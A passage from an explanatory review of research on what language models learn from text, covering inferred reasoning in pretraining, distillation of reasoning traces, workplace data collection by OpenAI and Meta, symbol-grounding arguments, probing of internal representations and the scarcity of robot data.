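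GPT-4o-mini has far more mathematical knowledge than TinyLlama, though, so some of the gain may come from that knowledge passing to the smaller model. The paraphrases with reasoning partly control for this, because GPT-4o-mini wrote them too. The gain over those paraphrases on MATH is 6 points. The GSM8K score fell from 33.6 to 20.2 when Ruan and colleagues mixed the same thoughts in as ordinary text, instead of keeping them separate and pairing each with the chunk it explains.

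### Doing without the stronger helper

A second experiment comes closer to testing whether a model can recover the missing process by itself. GPT-4o-mini wrote thoughts for only 240 million tokens of pages, enough to train TinyLlama to start writing its own. TinyLlama then wrote thoughts for another 1.92 billion tokens of pages, and Ruan and colleagues trained a fresh copy on the result. That copy wrote new thoughts for the same pages, and they repeated the cycle.

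Training a model on its own guesses needn't improve it, so there has to be some way to pick the better ones. The model drew four candidate thoughts for each chunk, and each got a weight:

$$w = \frac{P(Z, X)}{q(Z \mid X)}$$

The numerator of each weight is the probability the model gives to the thought and the text together, so it is higher for simple thoughts that make the text likely. The denominator is the probability that the model proposes that thought given the text, so it lowers the weight of thoughts the model is likely to propose. The procedure then picks one candidate at random, with probability proportional to its weight.

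Suppose that, given the factors of 8051, the model proposes the remark about 8100 only 30% of the time, although its own probabilities imply 72%. The remark gets a weight of 0.095/0.3, or 0.32, and "the writer guessed" gets 0.0375/0.7, or 0.05. With four candidates, the procedure selects the remark about 58% of the time. With more candidates, the figure approaches 72%. This gives the model better training data than it would normally produce, but it takes more computation.

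Scores on MATH rose over three rounds and levelled off in the fourth, although the fourth round still showed a gain after further training on MATH problems. The models beat TinyLlama trained only on the raw pages, both with equal computing power and with equal amounts of raw text. Drawing more candidates, up to eight, also helped. GSM8K scores fell over the rounds when the model got no further training on that kind of problem, but they stayed above the baseline. Ruan and colleagues suspect that training on so much mathematical text had made the model somewhat worse at ordinary language.

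This is good evidence that finished text contains recoverable information about process, at least for one small model and one subject. It is weaker evidence that the model recovers what the writer did, because the method gives more weight to thoughts that make the text more likely, whether or not the writer had them. An inferred thought for "8051 = 83 × 97" will probably be that 8051 is 8100 − 49, or 90² − 7², even if the writer found the factors by trying 22 divisors. The method can therefore teach derivations, but is less likely to teach what to do when stuck. Ruan and colleagues also note that a thought attached to a few sentences can't capture the planning of a whole paper or novel.

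### Copying answers and copying reasoning

Researchers can test this more directly by training a model to imitate a stronger one, because they can choose whether it sees the stronger model's reasoning or only its answers. When developers began training open models to imitate ChatGPT in 2023, they mostly used its answers. For *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) collected about 50,000 conversations that users had shared online, 27,000 answers from an existing comparison of ChatGPT with human experts, and 10,000 exchanges from chat servers. They trained models with 1.5 to 13 billion weights on up to 150 million tokens of this text.

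The results looked excellent at first. About 70 crowd workers compared the answers to 255 prompts, and rated roughly 70% of the imitator's answers as good as ChatGPT's or better. The imitator had certainly learned the manner. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the imitator did so 81% of the time, compared with 13% before training. (A second answer from ChatGPT matched the first in this way 83% of the time.)

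On tests with right answers, the imitators trained on the broad collection were no better than the models they started from, and sometimes worse. The 13-billion-weight model first scored 20 on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions answerable from Wikipedia. It scored 15 after training on the broad collection and 27 after training on 6,000 synthetic examples in the style of the test. ChatGPT scored 31. Copying answers could therefore transfer a narrow ability, but a broad mixture of answers mostly transferred style. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that developers should build better base models instead of relying on imitation.

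Two years later, copying looked much more promising. For *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) chose 1,000 difficult and varied questions and had a Gemini model write out its reasoning and answer to each. They then trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open model with 32 billion weights, to predict both the reasoning and the answers. The training took 26 minutes on 16 processors. On the 2024 AIME, an American school competition with 30 problems, the model's score rose from 26.7% to 50.0% (from 8 problems to 15). Its score also rose from 84.0% to 92.6% on MATH-500, a selection of problems from MATH, and from 49.0% to 56.6% on GPQA Diamond, a set of doctoral-level science questions.

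They raised the AIME score further, to 56.7%, without changing the weights. Whenever the model was about to stop thinking, they added the word "Wait" and let it continue, which often led it to find a mistake. The gain levelled off after about six additions, and too many could make the model repeat itself.

The Chinese company DeepSeek used far more examples. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes training smaller Qwen and Llama models on 800,000 samples from R1, the company's reasoning model, without using RL on the smaller models. The 32-billion-weight Qwen version scored 72.6% on the 2024 AIME. Even the smallest, with 1.5 billion weights, scored 28.9%, compared with 9.3% for the May 2024 version of GPT-4o. At 32 billion weights, imitating a good reasoner worked better than learning to reason by trial and error. A Qwen model of that size that DeepSeek trained with RL instead, for more than 10,000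 steps, scored 47.0%.

### Was it the visible reasoning?

The later learners' results may be due to seeing the process, since the learner in 2023 got only the equivalent of "83 × 97", while the learner in 2025 also got the remark about 8100. But a lot else had changed between these experiments. The later base models were much stronger and already solved most of MATH-500. The tasks also differed. Reasoning could hardly have helped much on Natural Questions, because it can't reveal who sang a particular song. A model that learns to write out its reasoning also uses many more tokens on each problem, so it does more calculation in addition to having learned from better examples.

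Visible reasoning alone can't explain the *s1* model's rise from 26.7% to 50% on the AIME, because other training examples with visible reasoning helped less or not at all. With 1,000 randomly chosen examples in place of the selected ones, the model scored 36.7%, and with 1,000 chosen only for variety it scored 26.7%, the same as before training. But the test had only 30 problems, so a difference of three or four may be luck. On MATH-500 the model scored above 90% with every selection, which suggests that the choice of examples matters less on easier problems.

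Muennighoff and colleagues think their base model already had the ability, presumably from seeing plenty of reasoning in trillions of tokens of training data, and that the 1,000 examples merely activated it. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) makes the stronger claim that the result reveals reasoning latent in the pre-trained weights. That is plausible, since 1,000 examples can't contain much mathematics, but the experiment doesn't show where the ability came from. It could have come from people's worked solutions, or from other AI models' reasoning in the training data. DeepSeek's researchers worried about the second possibility, so they repeated one of their RL experiments on a model released before the first reasoning models appeared.

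Better evidence comes from studies that keep the base model and the questions fixed and change only the training text. *Learning Teacher Output Preferences from Final Responses for Reasoning Distillation* (2026) used a model to reconstruct reasoning from DeepSeek's final responses, much as Ruan and colleagues had done with web pages. Learners trained on those responses alone did worse on both GSM8K and MATH-500 than learners trained on the reconstructions. The model that wrote the reconstructions may have added some mathematics that was not in the responses.

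*From Evidence to Judgment* (2025) made a similar comparison outside mathematics, on questions where the sources conflict and the right response is sometimes to decline to answer. Compared with training on answers alone, training with reasoning raised answer quality by 11.6 points for a Llama model and 16.8 for a Qwen model, and it made the models better at judging when to decline. The runs with reasoning had 3–6% more examples, which is probably too few to explain gaps that large.

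Training on reasoning can help even when the reasoning leads to a wrong answer. A grader judged only 53.6% of the answers in the *s1* examples correct. *Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision* (2025) trained a model with 7 billion weights only on reasoning that had led to wrong answers, written by a teacher model with 1.5 billion. The learner's average score rose from 30.7% to 43.8%. If it had been copying answers, its score should have fallen. Because the teacher was so small, the learner probably wasn't just absorbing a stronger model's knowledge either. Correct answers still helped, as a 14-billion-weight learner scored 53.5% after training only on correct examples and 50.3% after training only on incorrect ones.

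Some reasoning steps are more useful for training than others. *Revisiting Complete Reasoning Traces for Post-Training* (2026) kept 200 steps of each piece of reasoning and compared ways to choose them. Taking some from the beginning and some from the end worked better than taking all 200 from either, and the paper finds that the middle is often redundant. Models that already reason explicitly can stop doing so when developers fine-tune them on answers without reasoning, a problem that *Reasoning-Trace Collapse* (2026) examines.

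Together these studies are good evidence that visible reasoning is a cause of the improvement. They don't show that it explains the whole difference between 2023 and 2025, because the controlled gains are mostly smaller than the headline ones and come from different tasks. In almost all these experiments a machine wrote the reasoning, and DeepSeek had trained R1 with RL before the smaller models imitated it. The success of copying R1 is therefore weak evidence about how far human text alone could have gone.

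### What developers collect instead

One way to fill the gap is to have people write out their reasoning. *DeepSeek-R1* says earlier progress in reasoning depended heavily on such demonstrations, but that they are expensive to produce and limit a model to human ways of thinking. DeepSeek still collected thousands of examples of conversational, human-like thinking to start R1's training, because a version trained by RL alone mixed languages and was hard to read. The paper also reports that models trained on good outputs from a stronger model consistently beat those trained directly on human-generated data. One possible reason is that people leave out their false starts when they explain their reasoning. An expert explaining how to factorise 8051 will probably go straight to 8100 − 49 without mentioning what they tried first.

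In January 2026, Wired reported that OpenAI and Handshake AI, a supplier of training data, were asking contractors to upload work they had produced in past or current jobs. According to Storyboard18, an Indian business outlet, the requested files included Word documents, PDFs, presentations, spreadsheets and code repositories, and contractors had to remove confidential material themselves with a special tool. Outlook Business' *OpenAI Asks Contractors to Upload Real-World Work to Train Next-Gen AI Agents* says the files would help to train models, while Hills' *OpenAI Asks Contractors to Upload Real Past Work Samples* says they were for evaluating models.

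Each file came with the original request from a manager or client, which is useful because most documents on the web appear without the question they were written to answer. But a request and a finished spreadsheet don't show any of the work done in between, just as "Factorise 8051" and "83 × 97" don't show how the factors were found.

Meta has tried to record the steps that finished text leaves out. Its Model Capability Initiative, announced in April 2026, captures mouse movements, clicks, keystrokes and occasional screenshots from employees' work computers in the United States. A spokesperson told Fox News that Meta's "models need real examples of how people actually use" computers (*Meta tracks workers to train AI agents*). The Tech Portal's *Meta reportedly begins tracking employee mouse and keyboard activity to train AI* (2026) points out that the recordings can show how people switch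 between programs, use shortcuts and fix mistakes. Almost nobody writes these things down. An expert quoted in TechTarget's *Meta's AI training with keystrokes* says that synthetic data lacks people's unpredictable reactions to unexpected events, such as a window suddenly moving.

Employees objected to the recording, and by early June more than 1,500 people had signed a petition. Meta then let staff pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time or ask for an exemption, according to a memo seen by the BBC and cited in *Meta backs off tracking workers' keystrokes after they revolt* (Toohey, 2026). Later that month Meta suspended the project after employees' data had become visible across the company (TechSpot, *Meta hits pause on AI training project after employee data became visible*, 2026). *Meta investigates security concerns of internal mouse-tracking tech used to track employees*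 (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported that nobody knew how long the suspension would last.

These reports give no measured gain from the recordings, so the case for them still rests on reasoning about what should help. A record of actions also leaves out the reasons for them. Calculator keystrokes would show someone dividing 8051 by 7, 11 and 13 and then typing 8100 − 49, but not what made them think of that subtraction. A model might infer the reason, as TinyLlama did for web pages. Video that shows a result without labeling the actions poses a related problem for researchers.

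The closest measurement comes from agents trained to imitate another model's use of websites. *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026) trained a model on records of a Gemini model's actions and the reasoning it wrote before them. The learner completed 41.5% of the tasks in WebArena, a set of simulated websites. When trained on the same actions without the reasoning, it completed 33.6%. Cutting the reasoning off after 500 characters lowered the score further, to 31.0%, perhaps because the learner learned to stop mid-thought. The researchers also tried Gemini 3 Pro as the teacher, with a larger thinking budget. The written reasoning did not get longer, and the learner's score dropped to 24.4%. They attribute the drop to the learner having only the visible text to learn from.

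## Can a model learn about the physical world from text alone?

A model trained only on text may be given sentences saying that onions are round and make people cry, but it never sees or smells an onion. Philosophers use the term "grounding" for the connection of words to perception, action or the things they refer to, and some have argued that no amount of text can supply it. Researchers have since tested parts of that argument, and models trained on text have mostly done better than the early arguments led people to expect. The clearest exception is bodily movement.

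### The dictionary and the octopus

Harnad (1990), in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, asks the reader to imagine learning Chinese from a dictionary that defines Chinese words only in Chinese. Each definition leads to more unknown words, so the search never ends. Learning this way would be hard for someone who already speaks another language, though codebreakers have done something similar using their knowledge of the world. Harnad thought it was impossible for someone with no first language. He added in a footnote that the whole of Chinese literature wouldn't help either, so his argument directly challenges training on text.

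Harnad's own solution grounds only some words directly. Someone who can recognise horses and stripes by sight can read that a zebra is a horse with stripes, and then identify the first zebra they see. "Zebra" gets its grounding from "horse" and "stripes". Harnad suggested that a neural network could learn to connect the basic words to sensory input.

Harnad was writing about the AI of his day, programs that manipulated symbols by explicit rules, as *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) stresses. He even listed freedom from the grounding problem among the strengths of neural networks. But he meant networks that receive sensory input, and a text-trained model receives only symbols. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) therefore applies the grounding requirement to any system whose internal representations connect only to one another, through statistical associations.

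Harnad considered grounding a problem for explaining human minds, not for AI in general. He saw no reason to require grounding if symbols alone could produce all the performance that engineers wanted, though he suspected that it would help, especially in robotics and machine vision.

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, brought the argument to language models. They define meaning as a relation between expressions and what speakers use them to achieve:

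$$M \subseteq E \times I$$

Bender and Koller define meaning as the relation between expressions and communicative intents, such as getting somebody to open a window. Understanding an expression means recovering the intent behind it. A language model is trained only on expressions, so they argue that it has no way to learn meaning.

In Bender and Koller's thought experiment, two English speakers are stranded on separate islands and chat through an underwater telegraph cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English, but it becomes expert at predicting how one of them will reply to the other. Then it cuts the cable and takes that person's place. It manages small talk well, but when the other islander sends instructions for a coconut catapult, it doesn't know what a coconut or a rope is. It replies "Cool idea, great job!" because that usually followed messages of that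 sort. Later, a bear attacks the islander, who has only a couple of sticks and asks how to make a weapon, and the octopus can't help. GPT-2 generated "You're not going to get away with this!" when Bender and Koller gave it the bear question.

They define meaning in a way that rules out learning it from text alone, however well a system performs. They also predict that a system trained only on text would fail a sufficiently sensitive test, and this prediction has held up poorly. Current assistants can give sensible advice about bears and sticks, and most interrogators in Jones and Bergen's five-minute Turing test took GPT-4.5 for the human. These systems have had further training, and many have been trained on images, so they don't cleanly refute the prediction, but they suggest that the octopus thought experiment is a poor guide to what large-scale prediction can achieve.

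Bender and Koller anticipated the objection that more text might be enough. They replied that people keep having new things to say, so the octopus would have to memorise infinitely many pairs of messages and replies. That is true of a learner that only memorises, but an octopus that had worked out from the messages that ropes stretch, coconuts are heavy and levers multiply force could answer questions it had never seen. The disagreement is about whether text contains enough evidence to work such things out.

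They also conceded that some text contains more than form. One of their examples is a model trained on Java programs without ever seeing them run. Colleagues pointed out that public code includes unit tests, which state the output a program should give for a particular input. Bender and Koller accepted that a learner could get partial grounding from these tests, but only if its developer had equipped it to recognise them. The text that real models train on is richer than the octopus's telegrams, since ordinary web pages contain similar material. Designers write colours as numbers for the amounts of red, green and blue, and weather sites print temperatures next to dates and places.

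### What relations among words can supply

Suppose a text gives the distances between French towns but never a compass direction. A patient reader could draw an accurate map from these distances. It might be upside down or mirrored, because turning, flipping or shifting a map leaves every distance unchanged:

$$\lVert x_i - x_j \rVert = \lVert (Rx_i + t) - (Rx_j + t) \rVert$$

Here *x_i* and *x_j* are the positions of two towns, *R* is any rotation or reflection, and *t* is any shift. Once the reader learns the true positions of three towns that don't lie on one line, they can work out the position of every other town. The relations between towns determine the map's shape, and a few known positions connect it to the world. Harnad's zebra example similarly relies on a few words whose meanings are already connected to the world.

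Ordinary prose contains this kind of structure even though nobody intends it to. In 2009, Max Louwerse and Rolf Zwaan estimated the positions of American cities from patterns in how newspapers used the cities' names. This was possible because writers tend to mention neighbouring places in similar contexts.

Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick tested the idea of fixed points in *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces* (2022). They showed GPT-3 a few examples that linked words such as "left" to positions in a simple text grid, then asked about directions the examples hadn't covered. The largest model could often extend the pattern. It also succeeded when the researchers rotated the whole grid, but not when they assigned the directions at random, which destroyed the relations between them. So the model had already learned something like the relations between directions from text, and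 needed only a few examples to connect them to the grid.

Some philosophers think the structure amounts to meaning even without fixed points. Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill argue that a word's meaning is its conceptual role, or how it relates to other concepts. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) likewise suggests that meanings may be grounded in other symbols. This view fits some words better than others. A person can understand "prime number" or "treasurer" almost entirely through other ideas, but someone who knows how "cinnamon" relates to every other word and has never smelled it seems to be missing part of its meaning.

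Chalmers (2024), in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, takes a position between these. He argues that there could be pure thinkers, beings that can think but have never been able to sense. Such a being could presumably think about logic, numbers and its own existence. Chalmers holds that its thoughts would have content grounded in inference and, unlike Piantadosi and Hill, that this content can be true or false in the ordinary way. He accepts that a pure thinker would be seriously limited in what it could think about. He concludes that language models' lack of senses is not enough to show they can't think, but he doesn't conclude that they do think.

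Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, argue that models get round the grounding problem without solving it, by using content that people have already grounded. In their formal account, a person can reach conclusions about the world through experience or by reading. A model has no route through experience. Its answer in a situation *h* is sound if

$$P_{\text{AI}}(h) \subseteq P_{\text{human}}(h)$$

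so that everything it asserts is among the propositions an ideally informed person could draw from reliable content. This describes well why borrowed grounding is so useful, since somebody has already looked at nearly everything a user is likely to ask about. It is less useful for deciding how far a model could go beyond its sources, because a correct discovery that no reader could draw from existing content would count as a hallucination by definition.

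### People who have never seen

People who have been blind from birth know a great deal about the visible world. Studying what they know is the nearest human test of learning from text alone, because nobody has grown up with language and no senses. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) cites several studies in which people born with little or no sight represented colour concepts much as sighted people do.

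To study how blind people learn what animals look like, Judy Kim, Giulia Elli and Marina Bedny asked blind and sighted adults to order animals by size and sort them by shape, skin texture and colour (*Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, 2019). The two groups agreed substantially on everything except colour. Yet sighted people found colour the easiest of these qualities to put into words, so anyone who had simply remembered descriptions should have done best on it. The blind participants' mistakes suggested that they were inferring appearance from the kind of animal and where it lives. They might reason that a bat has the shape of a bird and the skin of a mammal. In a later study, Kim, Bedny and colleagues found that blind and sighted people also agreed about which kinds of object have a consistent colour and why, even where they disagreed about the colour itself.

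This is encouraging for learning from text, because it shows that language can support inferences about things the learner has never perceived. But blind people have other senses. They learn the shape of a cup by holding it and the layout of a street by walking down it. Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman's *Language and Experience* (1985) describes a blind girl, Kelli, who raised her hands when someone asked her to look up, whereas blindfolded sighted children tilted their heads back. Kelli took "look" to mean exploring with the hands, a meaning she had grounded in touch. Even Helen Keller, who was both deaf and blind, connected the word "water" to the water running over her hand.

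The evidence therefore shows that blind people can understand words about sight, but not that a person with no senses at all could, which is the position of a model trained only on text.

Children also learn from much less language than a model does, but they need more interaction with people. Bender and Koller cite studies in which Dutch children who chose to watch German television didn't learn German, and in which infants learned to distinguish Mandarin sounds by listening to a live speaker but not to a recording. They conclude that we shouldn't expect machines to learn meaning from form when children don't. But those children had heard only a few hours of a foreign language. Xu, Peng and colleagues estimate that GPT-3's training text would take a person 20,000 years to read. Learning without interaction might still work with that much text, though very inefficiently.

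### Finding maps and colours inside a network

When a language model reads "Nairobi", its network produces thousands of numbers, and researchers can test whether these contain the city's location. The usual tool is a linear probe, a simple formula trained to read one fact out of the network:

$$\hat{y} = w \cdot h + b$$

Here *h* is the list of numbers the network produces, *w* gives a weight to each of them, *b* is a constant, and *ŷ* is the estimate, for example of the city's latitude. The researcher sets *w* and *b* using cities whose latitudes are known, then tests the formula on different cities. If the estimates are accurate, the network already held the latitude in a form that a weighted sum can extract. Researchers use a simple probe because a more powerful one might compute part of the answer itself.

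In 2021, Mostafa Abdou and colleagues compared how language models arranged colour terms with a standard map of how different colours look to people. The two matched to a significant extent, more closely for warm colours than for cool ones. Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark later found that linear probes on Llama 2, which Meta had trained on text, could estimate well where places are and when historical figures lived. When Gurnee and Tegmark left an entire country or state out of the probes' training data, the probes tended to place it in the right direction from the others but not at the right point, much as one would expect of a map built from the relations between places.

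Newer work has extended both results. Nathan Godey and colleagues (2024) found that even very small models contain geographical information, and that larger ones contain more but keep the geographical bias of their training text. Raja Marjieh and colleagues (2024) asked GPT models to judge how similar pairs of colours, sounds and tastes were. The models' answers correlated with people's for all six types of sensation the study tested, and their colour judgements reproduced the colour wheel.

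In *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave the text-only Llama 3 descriptions of everyday objects, such as "Earth's natural satellite", and had it supply the word for each. With 24 worked examples in its context window, the model gave exactly the right word 89% of the time. The researchers then used the network's internal numbers, taken as it supplied each word, to calculate how similarly it represented any two objects.

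People had already made similar judgements from photographs, by picking the odd one out of three objects. The calculated similarities led to the same choice 52.4% of the time, compared with 43.5% for an older method that assigns each word a fixed list of numbers and 33.3% for guessing. A score of 100% was impossible because people don't always agree on these choices. The team also tested 66 other open models. The better models arranged the objects more like one another, and models whose arrangements were closer to Llama 3's tended to score higher on tests of language and reasoning.

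*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Minyoung Huh and colleagues, 2024) proposes that if models trained on text converge on one arrangement of their internal representations, it may be because they are all recovering the structure of the same world. The researchers tested this with captioned pictures, checking whether pictures that an image-trained network placed close together had captions that a language model also placed close together. The overlap was larger for more capable language models but still modest, and the researchers left open whether the remaining mismatch was noise or a real difference.

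In *Linearly Mapping from Image to Text Space*, Jack Merullo and colleagues trained only a linear map from an image network to a language model, leaving the weights of both unchanged. The language model could then describe pictures. A linear map is too simple to teach a model what dogs look like from scratch, so the two networks must already have represented some of the same distinctions in compatible ways.

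A probe can show that a model contains information, but not that the model uses it. To find out how models use the information they contain, researchers have to examine the models' answers.

### Comparing ratings of 4,442 words

Xu, Peng and colleagues compared models with people on about 4,442 English words, using two existing collections of human ratings. In one, 829 people rated words on qualities such as how pleasant, exciting or concrete they are. In the other, 3,500 people rated how strongly they experience what a word stands for through six senses, including sensations from inside the body, and through movements of five parts of the body. The team gave nearly the same instructions to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's PaLM and Gemini, four times each. Because the models kept responding that they had no body, the team asked them how strongly humans experience each word.

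People also disagree about such ratings, so the team compared how closely a model agreed with an individual person to how closely two people agreed with each other. The table counts the comparisons in which the model's agreement was not detectably lower.

| Type of dimension | All four models | GPT-4 alone |
|---|---|---|
| Non-sensorimotor (pleasantness, size and so on) | 16 of 28 | 7 of 7 |
| Sensory | 4 of 24 | 4 of 6 |
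| Motor | 2 of 20 | 2 of 5 |

GPT-4 produced all six of the sensory and motor matches, and the other three models produced none.

Matching another individual is an easier standard than it sounds, because a model can meet it while missing a good part of what people have in common. Correlation measures how closely two sets of ratings rise and fall together, from 0 for no relation to 1 for a perfect one. Suppose two people's ratings correlate at 0.36. If they differ only through random personal variation, each person's ratings correlate at √0.36, or 0.6, with the average of a large group. A model that also correlates at 0.6 with the group average will then correlate at 0.6 × 0.6, or 0.36, with each person, the same as their correlation with each other. The many failures on sensory and motor dimensions are more telling because the standard is this lenient.

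GPT-4's results were more mixed than the paper's title suggests. Its ratings correlated with the human averages at 0.93 for pleasantness, 0.76 for touch and 0.66 for hand and arm movements. For sight, touch, and hand and arm movements, its ratings were closer to individual people's ratings than those people's ratings were to each other. It did worst on hearing.

Xu, Peng and colleagues give two possible reasons why movement was harder than the senses. People may write less about movement, which would be a case of reporting bias, or understanding words for movement may depend more on having a body. The ratings can't show which explanation is right. More writing about movement would help if the first is right, but not if the second is.

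### Did training on images make the difference?

As far as Xu, Peng and colleagues could tell, GPT-4 and Gemini had been trained on images as well as text, and GPT-3.5 and PaLM on text alone. The team used the human ratings to measure how closely each of the 18 dimensions was related to vision. Concreteness, for example, was closely related, and taste hardly at all. GPT-4 improved most over GPT-3.5 on the dimensions most related to vision, and how closely a dimension was related to vision accounted for 70% of the variation in improvement. For Gemini's improvement over PaLM, the figure was 26%.

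That pattern would be expected if images had helped, but GPT-4 differed from GPT-3.5 in many other ways, and its developer has published few details. Gemini had also trained on images and still fell short on every sensory and motor dimension. DeepSeek-V3, a newer text model, performed about as well as GPT-4 on these ratings. Xu, Peng and colleagues mention this result in support of their wider conclusion, but it is also the hardest one to reconcile with the visual explanation. If a model can perform this well from text alone, GPT-4 may not have needed images. Marjieh and colleagues also found that training on images had not given GPT-4 a particular advantage in visual judgements.

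A smaller and older comparison by Sandro Pezzelle and colleagues found that adding images brought models closer to people's judgments about pairs of concrete words but did little for abstract ones. So images probably help with some visual knowledge, but the evidence that they are necessary for it is weak.

### What models mention when nobody asks

The question in a rating task specifies which quality the model should consider. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) tested what models bring up by themselves. They repeated two psychology experiments on 21 models, including Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and GPT-5.4. Each model received an abstract noun and listed whatever properties, situations or associations it came up with.

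In the first experiment, Chlapanis and colleagues used 293 nouns and four properties for each. Another AI model sorted the properties into senses and movement, emotions and inner states, social matters, and verbal associations. For "adventure", one person might mention mountains, excitement, friends and the word "journey", one from each category. The researchers calculated what share of each word's properties fell into each category, and how well these shares correlated between models and people across all the words. Having people redo the sorting for three of the models made almost no difference.

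The best model's average correlation with people was about 0.37, compared with an estimated 0.97 between two groups of people. In the second experiment, which used 236 abstract words, the correlations were 0.33 and 0.91. Models gave more verbal associations than people did and mentioned emotions and inner states less. The models resembled one another much more than they resembled people, and larger models were not reliably closer to people than smaller ones.

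Chlapanis and colleagues then had the same models rate 751 nouns on 14 given dimensions, such as colour, emotion and morality. The best correlation rose to about 0.76, against a human ceiling of about 0.89, and larger models did better. So the models could rate how strongly a word relates to emotion when asked, but when left to choose, they didn't bring up emotion for the same words as people did.

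The team found further signs of this inside two smaller models from Google's Gemma 3 family. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's activity into separate features, each active for only some inputs. For most dimensions, the best feature's correlation with human ratings was between 0.6 and 0.8. When the researchers forced a "social" feature to stay on, the model listed 14.7% more social properties. The features could therefore affect what the model wrote, but they did not normally do so in a way that made its responses match people's.

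Chlapanis and colleagues doubt that larger models and training on text alone will close the gap, because predicting words from other words encourages verbal association. That is plausible, but the experiments don't isolate text as the cause. The leading models had also trained on images, and all three had been further trained as assistants, which encourages tidy, dictionary-like answers. Prompting also affects results, as the persona did for GPT-4.5 in the Turing test. The nouns in the first experiment were translated from the German ones shown to the human participants, which may have lowered the correlation somewhat, but the second experiment gave much the same result.

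It is also unclear whether the gap makes a model less intelligent. Someone who hears "justice" and thinks of "law" and "fairness", when most people think of a courtroom or a feeling of anger, is unusual but not necessarily confused. The result is clearer evidence against these models being good imitators, since a perfect imitator would have produced the same lists as people.

Further training can change how models answer such questions. Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, trained GPT-4o-mini on human sensory and motor ratings for 2,358 English words and tested it on others. The correlation between the model's and people's patterns of which words are similar in bodily experience rose from 0.192 to 0.724. Training on Dutch ratings raised the correlation for English words to 0.577. It also improved the model's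 ratings of movement, although the Dutch ratings covered only the senses.

Ratings of some words can't reveal how people experience different ones, so the model must have had much of that information already, and the training must have taught it to turn that information into ratings. Some of the information may have come from images, which GPT-4o-mini can also process. But before the extra training, its visual ratings correlated with people's at −0.08, no better than chance, so experience with images had not given it human-like ratings even of sight. The improvement was also narrow, since the model's ratings barely improved when Wu and colleagues presented human judgements as questions and answers instead of ratings.

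### Reasoning about objects, and handling them

Having information about the physical world, using it, and acting on it are different abilities. A person can know where everything is in a kitchen but fail to think of it at the right moment, and still be unable to crack an egg neatly. There is strong evidence that models get this kind of information from text, but mixed evidence that they use it as people do. Reasoning about physical situations lies somewhere between using information and acting on it, because it requires a correct conclusion about objects but no movement.

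In a well-known demonstration from *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* (2023), Microsoft researchers asked an early version of GPT-4 how to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail. They described this version as not multimodal, meaning that it worked only with text. The model suggested laying the eggs on the book in three rows of three and resting the laptop on top, so that the eggs would share the weight. One good answer could be luck, and the researchers couldn't check whether the training text contained a similar puzzle.

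Anna Ivanova and colleagues ran a more systematic test, *Elements of World Knowledge*, in 2024. For example, if a piano is in front of Ali and he turns left, the piano is now on his right. A model that understands this should find "right" more plausible than "left", and the reverse if he turns right. The open models they tested, most of them trained on text alone, did worse than people overall, and spatial relations were among their hardest subjects. People rarely write down where a piano is after each turn, because anyone standing there can see it. The models tested were much less capable than current ones, so the result is better evidence of which knowledge is hard to learn from text than of what models still can't learn from it.

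Testing current leading systems can't answer this question, because few of them learned only from text. Claude Opus 5, for example, also learned from images and through RL. If it solves a problem about gears or folded paper, text alone may have been enough, or it may have needed the images or the RL. A clean test would be to train two large models on the same text, give only one of them images as well, and compare their answers to questions about the physical world.

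Acting on the world also requires connecting knowledge to what the senses are picking up at that moment. In 2011 Richard Held and colleagues reported on children in India who had been blind from birth until surgeons gave them sight. Soon after surgery, the children could match one object to another by touch alone or by sight alone, but they couldn't reliably recognise by sight an object they had just felt. Their good understanding of shape didn't transfer to the new sense. Within days or weeks, some of them had learned to match what they saw to what they had felt.

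A text-trained model that gets a camera is in a similar position, and Merullo's linear map suggests the basic connection between images and words can take little training to learn. Cracking an egg also requires continuous adjustment as the shell gives way, and developers look for examples of that adjustment in video and recordings of robots.

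## What do video and robot data add that text lacks?

A cook who reads "crack the egg on the rim of the bowl" learns what to do but not how hard to hit the egg. A video also shows how the hand holds the egg, how fast it moves and when the shell cracks. It doesn't show how hard the fingers press, because a gentle grip and a firm one look much the same until something breaks. It also doesn't show what the cook intended, since a cook who stops halfway to the bowl may be waiting, aiming or changing their mind.

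First-person video, recorded by a camera on someone's head or chest, shows what that person could see while acting, usually including their hands. Research collections can contain very little of it. Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) trained the model in *V-JEPA 2* on more than a million hours of video, but the one source they class as first-person contained 168 hours.

Robot demonstrations also record the commands. In the usual method, teleoperation, a person steers a robot arm by remote control while a computer stores the camera pictures and the arm's movements. Droid, a public dataset of such recordings, has seven numbers for each frame: three for the gripper's position, three for its orientation and one for how far it is open. The action is the change in those numbers from one frame to the next. Each recording is therefore a list of situations and actions, which is what behaviour cloning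 needs. But the numbers contain little information about touch, since a gripper closed around an egg gives the same reading as one closed around a stone of the same size.

### The 100,000-year data gap

In *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap”* (2025), the Berkeley roboticist Ken Goldberg gives the best-known estimate of how scarce such recordings are. He estimates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read or view the training data of a large vision-language model, which takes in pictures as well as text. The largest robot dataset reported at the time held about one year of recordings and took many people and robots most of a year to make. At that rate, he calculates, it would take 100,000 years to collect enough data to train a robot on as much as ChatGPT.

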